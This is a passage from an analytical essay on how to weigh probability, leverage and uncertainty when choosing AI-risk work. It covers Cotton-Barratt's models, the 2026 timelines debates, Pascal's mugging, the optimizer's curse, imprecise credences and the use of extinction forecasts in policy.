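The factor of 10 for total work decides this result, and it depends on an argument about problems whose difficulty nobody knows. Cotton-Barratt set the argument out in an earlier essay. Suppose that work on a problem achieves nothing until it reaches some threshold D, and then solves the problem completely. We don't know D, even to the nearest factor of ten. A simple way to express this is to spread our probability evenly over the logarithm of D, between the lowest plausible difficulty, x, and the highest, y. The chance that z units of work will be enough is then

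P(D ≤ z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If the problem might take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, with equal probability for each factor of ten, then each factor of ten gets 25 per cent and each doubling gets about 7.5 per cent. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 therefore adds as much to the chance of success as going from 1,000 to 2,000, which takes ten times as much work. One more researcher-year adds about 1/(z × ln(y/x)) to the chance of success, where z is the number of researcher-years already completed and x and y are the lower and upper ends of the range. That is 0.11 percentage points after 100 researcher-years and 0.011 after 1,000.

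The relevant z is the total work done by the deadline, because an extra year of work now makes a difference only if everyone's combined effort would otherwise fall just short. If we don't know that total, we should average its reciprocal rather than the total itself. For example, if a problem is equally likely to receive 100 or 1,000 units of work, the average reciprocal is 0.0055, the same as for a known total of about 182. Using the average total of 550 would make the problem look about three times as crowded as it should.

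Not every problem behaves like this. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where each payment removes about the same amount regardless of past spending. With constant returns, r drops out of the formula and Cotton-Barratt's 3.3 becomes 0.33, which favours late AI threefold. If the value of an extra unit falls with the square root of the total, the result is 1.04, practically a tie. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that his models' results depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption. The assumption seems roughly right for the researcher's proposals, since a government gains more from the first competent plan than from the tenth, but nobody has measured how quickly the gain shrinks.

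### The growth model and the spread of estimates

The first model assumes that extra work today has no effect on how much work other people do later. This is probably false, because researchers train students and their papers attract newcomers. Cotton-Barratt's second model goes to the opposite extreme and assumes that work on each problem grows exponentially from whatever exists already. Someone who adds 1 per cent to the total today then keeps it 1 per cent higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, an extra 1 per cent is worth the same whenever the deadline comes, so what matters is how little work it takes to add 1 per cent now. If h is the work people have done so far,

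v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × h(L)/h(S)

The median estimate was that late AI had received three times as much work as early AI. The ratio of the value of work on early AI to that of work on late AI is therefore 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on late AI is worth about 1.5 times as much.

Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between. The second, for example, favours late AI too strongly because it assumes the field grows at the same rate for decades. But the disagreement among the people he asked was larger than the difference between the models. The table shows how each result changes when one median is replaced by the lowest and the highest estimate he collected.

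| Estimate that varies | First model (3.3 at the medians) | Growth model (0.66 at the medians) |
|---|---|---|
| Relative probability, 0.17 to 1.7 | 2.6 to 26 | 0.5 to 5.1 |
| Relative relevance, 0.5 to 3 | 1.1 to 6.6 | not used |
| Relative total work, 1.4 to 30 | 0.5 to 9.9 | not used |
| Relative past work, 1 to 10 | not used | 0.2 to 2.2 |
| All of them together | 0.12 to 153 | 0.17 to 17 |

The bottom row overstates the disagreement, because it combines extreme answers that may have come from different people. A fairer check is to keep the median probability and try all 25 combinations of the five estimates of relevance and the five of total work. Work on the early AI scenario is worth more in 19 of them. In the growth model, it is worth more with two of the five estimates of past work. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that work on one scenario isn't several orders of magnitude more valuable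 than work on the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one will often be better than a typical opportunity in the other.

The numbers are out of date. He counted arrival by 2035 as "soon", and someone who shares Kokotajlo's median of 2030 would now consider early arrival more likely than late. A probability ratio of 1 instead of 0.22 would raise the first result from 3.3 to 15 if the other inputs had stayed the same, but they haven't, because many more people work on early AI now than in 2015.

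### The break-even credence

Someone who trusts her estimate of leverage more than her credence can turn the calculation round and ask how likely a scenario would have to be. Suppose that exactly one of two scenarios will happen, that she gives the first a credence of p, and that work on it does k times as much good there as work on the second does in the second. She should work on the first if p × k is greater than 1 − p, which means

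p > 1/(1 + k)

Cotton-Barratt's medians for relevance and total work give k = 1.5 × 10 = 15, so work on early AI is worth more than work on later AI at any credence in early AI above 1/16, or about 6 per cent. In the growth model, k is 3 and this break-even credence is 25 per cent. His colleagues' median ratio of 0.22 corresponds to a credence of 18 per cent in early AI, assuming that AI arrives in one of the two periods. The models lead to different conclusions from the same probability because 18 per cent is above the first break-even credence and below the second.

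The formula assumes that each kind of work is useless in the other scenario. If the alternative is useful in both scenarios, as reliability work is, the break-even credence rises to 1/k. The change is negligible when k is 15, but when k is 2 the break-even credence rises from 33 to 50 per cent.

The break-even credence of 20 per cent falls if the work on the explosion has some other use. Suppose the researcher wrote her proposals so that governments could also use them in smaller AI emergencies, and they did 10 units of good in a world without an explosion. Their expected value would be 100p + 10(1 − p), which exceeds 20 when p is above about 11 per cent. She may find it easier to add a modest second use like this than to improve her estimate of p.

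### When a test is worth its cost

The value of information is the expected gain from learning something before choosing what to do. For the researcher, a test of the intelligence explosion has this value only if at least one possible result would move her credence across the break-even line. Otherwise she will do the same thing whatever the test shows.

The proposed experiment would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets. With the error rates assumed earlier, it is equally likely to lower her calculated probability of an explosion from 32 per cent to 17 or raise it to 46. If her break-even credence is 6 per cent, she works on the explosion after either result, so the experiment is worth nothing to her. No other experiment on the compute bottleneck could change her choice either, since even certainty that computing power limits research would leave her probability at 7 per cent.

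At a break-even credence of 20 per cent, the experiment is worth 1.5 units on average. Half the time it lowers her probability to 17 per cent, and she gains 3 units by switching from proposals worth 17 to reliability work worth 20. If other teams have raised her break-even credence to 40 per cent, she would start with reliability work, and the encouraging result would move her to proposals worth 23 units (46 per cent of 50). The average gain is again about 1.5 units.

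She also has to account for what she loses by waiting. With no rival teams and with the experiment's help, her two years are worth about 33 units, so spending two months waiting for the result would lose her 2.8 units, nearly twice what the result is worth. The experiment might still be worth running for the field, because everyone whose credence is near their own break-even line could use the same result.

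Information about leverage may take much less effort to get. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that her proposals would add 100 units and that rival teams have reduced this to 50. At a credence of 36 per cent, the proposals are worth 27 units on average, more than the 20 from reliability work, so she would write them if she asked nobody. If she asks first, half the time she learns that nobody else is writing any, and hers are worth 36. The other half, she learns that rivals have reduced the value of hers to 18, and does the reliability work instead. The average is 28. An afternoon of phone calls would therefore gain her 1 unit, compared with 1.5 from an experiment that might take a company months. Cotton-Barratt similarly suggested that better estimates of his inputs could be valuable, because the inputs had received little attention and replacing one person's estimates with another's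 could reverse the conclusion.

### The 2026 dispute over leverage

Most of the recent argument about leverage concerns dates. People with "short timelines" expect AI to automate its own research within a few years. Many people think that even those who doubt such dates should give them extra weight, because few people are preparing for them and the danger would be greatest. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, argues that this view leaves out half of the calculation. MacAskill and Taylor compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

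MacAskill and Taylor treat the value of work against an AI takeover as the amount it reduces the probability of a takeover multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Preventing a takeover therefore achieves less if a small group then seizes power. The value of work that improves the future in other ways, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, is the size of the improvement multiplied by the probability that no takeover ruins it.

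To compare how good the future would be if automation came by 2027 or by 2035, Taylor and MacAskill each guessed four probabilities for each date. These were the chances that the world avoids being run by fewer than twenty people, that it avoids other catastrophes such as war and engineered pandemics, that power goes to people with good enough values, and that those people make no serious mistakes as they reflect and bargain with others. Multiplied together, Taylor's guesses made the future 29 per cent more valuable in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and MacAskill's made it 54 per cent more valuable. Reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore do as much good as reducing it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 world.

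MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that well-informed researchers who can start immediately meet that condition and should focus on early dates. They doubt that funders meet it, because nobody can spend tens of billions of dollars well in two years. A slower transition might also allow funders to hire AI systems as researchers. For work that improves the future in other ways, they tentatively favour focusing on dates around 2045, when they think a takeover is less likely.

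The 29 and 54 per cent figures are very weak evidence. MacAskill and Taylor admit that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have made short timelines come out best. Their estimates of the future's value also differ from each other by a factor of three to five, depending on the date. In both sets of guesses, most of 2035's advantage comes from the probabilities about values and reflection, which are the hardest to check, and little comes from those about coups, wars and pandemics. Even if the figures were right, they would be small compared with the disagreement over total work in Cotton-Barratt's survey, where answers ran from 1.4 to 30. The two-factor account is the part worth keeping, and MacAskill and Taylor also consider it more important than the numbers.

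They also list growth as a reason to favour later dates. The effective altruism community, which supports much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight years at 25 per cent would multiply its resources about sixfold. Advocates of short timelines argue the opposite from the same growth, since a fixed contribution would then be about a sixth as large a share of the total. Both can be right about different kinds of work. Money in an investment fund might grow with the field, as might a programme that trains researchers who train others, but a technical paper written now doesn't. Cotton-Barratt's first model fits the paper and his second fits the training programme.

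In the Forethought essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord accepts hedging against early AI but not betting on it. Hedging means giving early dates somewhat more effort than their probabilities alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them, while betting means acting as if early arrival were settled. Ord thinks governments and universities hedge too little and the specialists may already have started to bet, though he adds that nobody can see all of the specialists' work.

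His example is a book that would need about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have had. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that transformative AI arrives early.

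The 20 per cent loss is smaller than many people assume, but the author also has to consider what else she could do. By the break-even formula, a project that helps only if AI arrives within five years beats the book if it has more than four times the leverage. Ord says that the neglect of early scenarios sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. But the book might keep some of its value if AI came early. Nesov argues in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) that AI systems doing research could take up unfinished agendas, which would also give people more say over what those systems work on.

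Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people should still focus on short timelines. *Timelines to what?*, a 2026 post from Multiplier, reports that he gives full automation of AI research a 25 per cent chance by September 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031. At 50 per cent, a project for the early scenario needs only slightly more leverage than its rival, rather than the four times as much implied by Ord's one in five (though Ord's figure is for transformative AI, a somewhat different event). Greenblatt and Ord could therefore agree about leverage and still recommend different work. Greenblatt also thinks leverage is higher in early scenarios, because few people are working on them and we can target the work better when we probably know which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. These two reasons correspond to the r and the n in Cotton-Barratt's formula.

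The Multiplier post combines probability and leverage in one distribution over when people will make the decisions that matter most for how AI turns out, which may be well before or after AI reaches a given capability. Greenblatt's rough estimate puts 15 per cent of the importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent later. The post then multiplies the first figure by 3 for higher leverage, leaves the middle two unchanged and divides the last by 3. Rescaled to add up to 100, the shares become 44, 24, 19 and 13, so the years before 2029 go from the smallest share to the largest.

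The post applies this to someone considering a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028, which would make her 40 per cent more effective from then until 2036. Before the adjustment for leverage, she gives up about 15 points of importance while she studies and gains 18, which is 40 per cent of the 45 points in the years that follow, so the degree is worth taking. After the adjustment, she gives up 44 points and gains 17, so it is no longer worth taking.

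The author says that the multipliers may be completely wrong, since they come from a 2024 survey that asked a slightly different question. But the conclusion doesn't require a factor near 3, because the degree stops being worthwhile once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years (1.2 × 15 is 18). Dividing the 3 by MacAskill's 1.54, in case the 3 measures only the reduction in risk, still leaves 1.9. The assumption that the degree would make her 40 per cent more effective is weaker. If it doubled her effectiveness, she would gain 45 points before the adjustment, and a multiplier of 3 would make the choice a tie.

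### Assuming whatever makes the work matter

All these calculations give a scenario extra weight for its leverage but still multiply by its probability. A more radical approach is to assume that the scenario in which one's work matters is the real one. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (landfish, 2022) takes a version of this advice from the card game Magic: The Gathering. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless she draws one of two particular cards from the forty left in her deck. Her chance is 5 per cent, but without one of those cards she loses whatever she does, so she should play as if she will draw one of them. Expected value gives the same answer, because the break-even credence is zero when the alternative is worth nothing.

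Landfish was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written that humanity was very likely doomed, and wanted a more motivating way to think about such odds. There is also a sound argument for paying attention to the worlds where success is possible. In *MIRI's Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a 2017 dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky describes a project with odds of a million to one against it. Advice that improves the odds fivefold raises its chance of success from 0.0001 per cent to 0.0005 per cent. The same improvement would take a project with a 15 per cent chance to 47 per cent. Effort raises the chance of success far more where the outcome is still open, but that doesn't make it any more likely that we live in such a world.

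Yudkowsky also uses the dialogue to warn against relying on unlikely assumptions. A character whose plans look hopeless suggests assuming that the bad news is false, since victory is only possible if it is. The other replies that she could just about imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, but that doing it more than once is "sheer madness", because the unlikely assumptions soon add up. Three independent assumptions that each have a probability of 30 per cent have a 2.7 per cent chance of all being true. To have the same expected value as a project that needs none of them, a project that needs one must do 3.3 times as much good if it holds, and a project that needs all three must do 37 times as much if they all hold.

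The researcher may have made such assumptions without noticing. Her figure of 100 units depends on governments using her proposals. Suppose they would do so only if the explosion were slow enough for officials to react, the company involved told them about it, and they had already read the proposals. If each condition has a probability of 30 per cent and the three are independent, the 100 units shrink to 2.7. At her credence of 36 per cent, the expected value is about 1 unit, compared with 20 for the reliability work. The conditions are probably connected, because a government that requires companies to report is also more likely to have officials who read such proposals. But even if she keeps the first condition at 30 per cent, gives the second 60 per cent if the first holds, and gives the third 80 per cent if both hold, the expected value is only about 5 units, so she should still choose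 the reliability work.

Expected value calculations can include more than one unlikely assumption. Cotton-Barratt's case for early AI depends on a scenario with a probability of 18 per cent, and it is respectable because the calculation includes that probability. Yudkowsky's limit of one unlikely assumption is better understood as a precaution for people who assume away each new difficulty without multiplying the probabilities together, and who may end up making detailed plans for a world with a probability of 1 per cent.

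Landfish agrees that people should not adopt comfortable assumptions, but distinguishes them from things that must go right for any plan to succeed. It is reasonable to work on one of these necessary conditions even if the others are unlikely to be met. Suppose survival requires three independent achievements, each with a 30 per cent chance, and a researcher can raise one of them to 40 per cent. The chance of survival rises from 2.7 to 3.6 per cent. The researcher can do this work without believing that the other two achievements will happen, but its value is the 10-point increase multiplied by the 9 per cent chance that both do.

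Commenters on the post doubt that people will keep to this distinction. One points out that it is easier to think of a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so the advice could do harm overall even if it misled only a few readers. Others object that a card player can work out which cards would save her, but nobody can list the equivalents in the real world. One possibility people may overlook is that things are less desperate than they look. The card player might have a 5 per cent chance of drawing the card she needs, but have to give up her defences to use it. If there is a 10 per cent chance that her opponent's next attack is too weak to finish her, playing for the draw lowers her chance of winning.

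## When probabilities are tiny or unreliable

A card player who needs one of two cards has a 5 per cent chance of changing the result of the game. The researcher's chance of changing how an intelligence explosion turns out is probably much smaller. Her credence of 36 per cent is only the probability that an explosion happens. If one does happen, governments might not use her proposals, or might have done the same things without them.

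The 100 units she assigned to the proposals already average over all this. They could stand for a sure gain of 100 units in any explosion, or for a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 100 million. The expected value is the same, but many people who would work for the sure gain distrust the one-in-a-million version.

According to a summary of her paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, Petra Kosonen estimates that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the probability of human extinction by at least 1 in 100,000. She assumes that AI has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction in the next hundred years and that the money removes a hundredth of that risk, which she considers conservative. At this rate, $10,000 lowers the probability by 1 in 10 billion. If the researcher's two years cost $400,000, they lower it by 1 in 250 million. Someone who calls the chance too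 small to bother with could mean the risk itself or one person's effect on it, and Kosonen answers the two objections separately.

### Pascal's mugger and the devil's tickets

Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal doubts this, but he maximises expected value and puts no upper limit on how good an outcome can be. The offer gives him an expected gain of nearly 100 units, which implies a chance of about 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will deliver, if each day is worth one unit. Pascal hands over the wallet. If he had thought the chance was smaller, the mugger could have made up for it by promising more days.

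*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that expected value theory is not the only theory with this difficulty. In its main example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and works with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only a thousandth. The person accepts 50,000 swaps and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

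Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough prize. A timid theory sometimes refuses to trade a prize for a very slightly lower chance of a bigger one, no matter how much bigger. A theory that is neither must deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The proof follows the devil's method. Unless a theory is timid, a big enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slight drop in its probability, so a series of improvements can lead from a certain prize to one with as small a probability as we like.

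*How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton, 2019) argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake, because people who always maximize expected utility will in some situations needlessly end up poor and close to death. The blog post *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities* lists several proposed thresholds. Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man will die on a given day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is just high enough to exclude the mugger.

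Anyone using a threshold must also decide how finely to describe events. Kosonen points out that an asteroid strike on a particular date falls below the threshold, while a broader description of the same danger may not. The researcher's 36 per cent, spread evenly over ten years, comes to just under 1 in 10,000 a day. With Buffon's threshold, she could ignore the possibility of an explosion on each day of the decade while believing that the chance of an explosion during the decade is more than one in three. A more careful rule ignores a small amount of probability at the best and worst ends of the whole range of outcomes. Cibinel (2023) argues that this rule, like any other precise way of ignoring small chances, leads either to choices like Pascal's or to circular preferences.

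Wilkinson (2022), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the conclusion that Monton wants to avoid. He defines fanaticism as the view that, for any guaranteed finite value and any probability above zero, however tiny, there is some larger finite value that would be better to have at that probability. In his main example, a donor can prevent one death from malaria for certain, or pay for research with an almost negligible chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. Wilkinson agrees that funding the research seems absurd, but replies that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. He cites a finding that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

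His main argument is that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. Suppose we avoid fanaticism by saying that extra happy lives add less and less to the value of the world, up to some limit. The value of a gamble then depends on how many happy lives there have already been, so a donor might need to know how well people lived in ancient Egypt before she could choose between two charities. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes an equally strange consequence of accepting fanaticism. Nobody can be completely certain that infinite value is impossible, so in practice a fanatic should spend all her time looking for actions that make infinite value very slightly more likely.

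### Which of these arguments apply to the researcher

None of these arguments applies to her 36 per cent, because even the strictest proposed threshold is thousands of times lower. The arguments could apply only to the chance that her own work changes the outcome. That chance, 1 in 250 million, is below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but about 8 million times higher than Monton's.

Anyone who ignores a chance of that size also has to ignore it in the alternatives. The reliability work may get much of its value from a small chance of preventing a large accident, and the same is true of most individual contributions to large projects. Kosonen makes this point with an asteroid heading for Earth. Suppose (the numbers are invented) we have 100,000 cheap interceptors, each with a 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. Launching them all would give us a 99 per cent chance of surviving, but nobody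 will launch if everyone in charge of an interceptor follows Buffon's rule.

Kosonen concludes that we should perhaps consider the probability that a whole group makes a difference. A commenter on the summary objects that each person can choose only her own action, so the group's probability isn't a feature of any option available to her. That seems right, but the problem with the threshold remains. Someone who maximizes expected value will launch her interceptor without considering the group, because even a very small chance of saving everyone is worth a small sacrifice.

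Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that if we think about a long series of decisions, all but the most risk-averse of us would prefer to maximize expected value every time. This is a good argument for accepting ordinary risks. If someone works on ten independent scenarios, each with a probability of 36 per cent, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one will happen. The argument is less persuasive when the probability is 1 in 250 million, because even a thousand such projects would together have only about one chance in 250,000 of making a difference.

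To check whether her choice depends on any of this, the researcher can leave out the distant future and see if the answer changes. Kosonen compares AI safety with the Against Malaria Foundation, which she estimates saves 2.5 lives for $10,000. If the same amount spent on AI safety lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 10 billion, it saves 0.8 of a life, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. The malaria charity then does about three times as much good. AI safety does more good if extinction would mean the loss of more than 25 billion lives. With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, as Kosonen assumes, there would be that many lives within about 180 years. If the risk from AI is 5 per cent, which Kosonen gives as the median expert estimate, and the money still removes the same fraction of it, AI safety does more good even if we count only people alive today.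 The case for the work therefore doesn't depend on trillions of descendants. The researcher should be much more suspicious of a project that relies on them to make up for a chance of 1 in 10^20.

### The optimizer's curse

These estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more, and errors that large are a problem even for people who have no objection to small probabilities. Suppose ten projects are each worth exactly 20 units, and the researcher's estimates are unbiased but have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of her ten estimates will average about 35, so if she chooses that project, she will expect about 35 units and get 20. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. It gets worse as she compares more options. It also makes her more likely to choose the options she knows least about, which usually include projects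 for untested scenarios, because their estimates have the largest errors.

The remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what she would expect of a project of that kind before looking at its details. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, recommended this in 2011 to donors who took rough calculations literally. If the prior and the errors are both normally distributed, the adjusted value is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation.

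Suppose projects of some kind have an average value of 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and a rough calculation gives one of them a value of 10, with a standard deviation of 3. Weighting by inverse variance gives the prior a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/9, so the prior gets nine tenths of the total weight. The adjusted value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9. If a more careful calculation gave 10 with a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value would be 5.5.

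If the errors grow in proportion to the claims, an estimate of 100 has a standard deviation of 30. Its adjusted value is only 1.1, lower than that of the estimate of 10. Past a certain point, a larger claim counts for less, so the mugger's promise would be worth almost nothing.

That result depends on the normal distribution, under which very valuable projects are practically impossible. If some projects are hundreds of times better than average, it makes more sense to apply the method to the logarithms of the values. If a typical value is 1, and the prior and the estimate are each uncertain by a factor of about three, an estimate of 10 becomes about 3 and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 32. Large estimates still shrink a great deal, but not to nothing, so Karnofsky's method is a good reason to discount rough estimates but a weaker reason to dismiss extreme ones.

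At a credence of 36 per cent, the researcher's proposals have an expected value of 36 units, against 20 for the reliability work. Suppose that the estimate of 36 has a standard deviation of 40, and that research projects in general average 20 units with a standard deviation of 20. The estimate then gets a fifth of the weight and the general average gets the rest, so the adjusted value is about 23, still slightly above the 20 for the reliability work. If policy proposals average only 10 units, because most go unread, the adjusted value is about 15 and she should do the reliability work. However, if she had already allowed for unread proposals in her original figure of 100 units, this adjustment would count the same fact twice. She could improve her prior estimate of the average for policy proposals by finding out what became of earlier proposals for emergencies that had not yet happened.

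### Holding a range of credences

The researcher has so far used a single number for her credence. But her calculation from the feedback loop gave anything from 7 to 56 per cent, depending on how much weight she put on the compute-limited model, and she had little evidence about the right weight. She could instead hold an imprecise credence, a range of probabilities used when the evidence doesn't single out one.

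The philosopher James Joyce defended such ranges in 2010 with the example of a coin that could have any bias. Someone who insists on precise probabilities may treat every bias as equally likely, which gives heads a probability of one half. But this also commits her to a probability of exactly 17/101 for fewer than 17 heads in 100 tosses, slightly more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. Nothing she knows about the coin supports such an exact figure. Joyce argued that credences should be only as specific as the evidence behind them.

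A range often makes no difference to the decision. Suppose the researcher's proposals would do 320 units of good in an explosion, so that against reliability work worth 20 her break-even credence is about 6 per cent. If her range is 10 to 40 per cent, the proposals are worth between 32 and 128 units, and she should write them whichever number in the range is right. If her range is 2 to 40 per cent, they are worth between 6.4 and 128, and the range alone doesn't settle the choice. (If the proposals would do only 100 units of good, as she first assumed, the break-even credence is 20 per cent and neither range settles it.)

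Philosophers and economists have suggested several rules for the unsettled case.

| Rule, with a range of 2 to 40 per cent | Proposals | Reliability work | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the lowest expected values | 6.4 | 20 | Reliability work |
| Compare expected values at the midpoint, 21 per cent | 67 | 20 | Proposals |
| Compare the most that each choice could lose against the other | 13.6 | 108 | Proposals |
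| Allow any option that is best somewhere in the range | Best above 6 per cent | Best below 6 per cent | Either |

Comparing the lowest values is very cautious. It would lead to the same choice if the range were 2 to 90 per cent, because only the bottom of the range matters. The midpoint rule amounts to holding a single credence, calculated from the two ends of the range, which are the numbers she is least sure of. Comparing possible losses takes account of how lopsided the stakes are, but adding a third project can change which of the original two ranks higher. The permissive rule accepts that the evidence doesn't settle the matter and lets her choose on other grounds, such as which project suits her skills.

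Adam Elga objected to ranges in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, also from 2010. His argument uses two bets, one offered straight after the other. With amounts chosen to fit the researcher's range, she loses £90 on bet A if an explosion happens and wins £15 if it doesn't. On bet B, she wins £95 if it happens and loses £10 if it doesn't. If she takes both, she gains £5 whatever happens. Bet A is worth taking at any credence below 14 per cent and bet B at any credence above 10, so a person with a single credence will always take at least one. With a range of 2 to 40 per cent, each bet looks good at one end and bad at the other. The permissive rule allows her to refuse both bets and so give up a guaranteed £5, and the cautious rule requires her to do so if she considers the bets one at a time.

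Defenders of ranges can reply that if she knows both bets are coming, she should evaluate them together, and taking both is better than refusing both at every probability in her range. This is reasonable, but it requires her to look ahead. A researcher who declines to work on the explosion because it may never happen, and later declines a ten-year project because an explosion may overtake it, has in effect made the same mistake of refusing both bets. The permissive rule is the best of the four if the bettor applies it to her plans as a whole.

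The ends of a range are also hard to justify. Raising the bottom from 2 to 7 per cent would settle the choice, and she may be no surer of the 2 than she was of the 36. She can at least work out that she would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.3 to lift the bottom from 2 per cent to the break-even credence. The ratio of 1.3 that she took from the 2026 evidence would lift it only to 2.6 per cent.

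Probability ranges cause more trouble when the researcher isn't sure whether her work would help or harm. Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), distinguished two kinds of ignorance about distant consequences. In the first, we have no more reason to expect good effects than bad ones. Helping someone across a road might accidentally cause a disaster, but it is equally likely to prevent one, so we can treat these possibilities as cancelling out. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, answer the mugging similarly, by comparing the mugger's offer with many symmetrical possibilities. In Greaves's second kind, we have particular reasons to expect good effects and particular reasons to expect bad ones, and no way to weigh them. The researcher's proposals, for example, might help a government keep control of an explosion, or might show a government how to use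 one to seize power.

Suppose the effect of the proposals in an explosion lies between −50 and 100 units. Their expected value then lies between −18 and 36 at a credence of 36 per cent, and between −50 and 100 at 100 per cent. So learning more about whether an explosion is coming would not help her choose. She would need to learn how governments use such plans, or redesign hers to be harder to misuse.

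### Whether governments should use such probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think that ranges and adjustments can't make the estimates reliable enough for public use. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability of human extinction from AI to a sceptic. She can point to similar past events, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superintelligent machine. She can derive the number from a reliable theory, as astronomers partly do for asteroid impacts, but no such theory exists for technology and politics. Or she can ask people to trust her judgement, but forecasters' judgements differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, the upper-quartile estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 12 per cent among AI experts, while the median among superforecasters was 0.38 per cent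 and their lower quartile was close to zero.

More data of the usual kind would not help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low probability of extinction, but it would describe present systems rather than the future ones that people worry about.

Good track records don't solve the problem either, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it, while the other never reports less than 1 per cent. The second forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but such events are so rare that the error hardly affects her average score. To be 95 per cent sure of identifying the better forecaster, we would need about a hundred million forecasts with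 one common scoring method and about a trillion with another.

This argument is very strong for extinction and much weaker for an intelligence explosion. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 30 per cent to events that happen 10 per cent of the time, and another gives 10 per cent. After about forty forecasts, there is a 95 per cent chance that the first forecaster will have the worse score. We still don't have forty events that resemble an intelligence explosion. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can usefully forecast clearly defined AI milestones. A question such as METR's, about AI progress at three times its former speed, is closer to a milestone than to extinction.

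Their objection is also limited to public policy, and they say that forecasts may help private decision-makers. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, whereas the researcher doesn't have to justify her credence to anyone before she decides how to spend two years. The podcast Doom Debates overlooks this in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), which accuses them of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". They agree that we can assign probabilities to unique events, but deny that a government may impose large burdens on people because of a number that nobody can explain.

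In a more practical reply, *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy because people can use them to see who consistently predicts AI progress accurately, and can use them alongside scenario planning. This is a good reason to keep publishing forecasts of AI progress, though it doesn't solve the problem of exaggerated small risks.

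A reader of the original essay found a more serious weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. The reader asks how they can be confident about the effect of restrictions when the risk is so uncertain, and whether policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. That is fair for very costly measures, but a government that does nothing also relies on a judgement about how likely the danger is.

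The dispute matters less for cheap measures. A contingency plan that costs 1 unit and saves 100 in an explosion is worth having at any probability above 1 per cent, so officials who put the probability at 8 per cent and those who put it at 20 per cent can both support it. Most of the researcher's proposals are of this kind. A proposal to halt AI development now would need a much better-supported probability estimate.

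Governments could also ask for more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) recommends asking separately how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against. He imagines a die with a star on one face, two blank faces and three faces that nobody has seen. The evidence for rolling a star, which he calls Belief, is 1/6. The evidence against it is 2/6, and subtracting that from 1 gives a Plausibility of 4/6. Someone who guesses from the three visible faces would give a probability of 1/3, and a reader who saw only that number wouldn't know that half the die is unknown.

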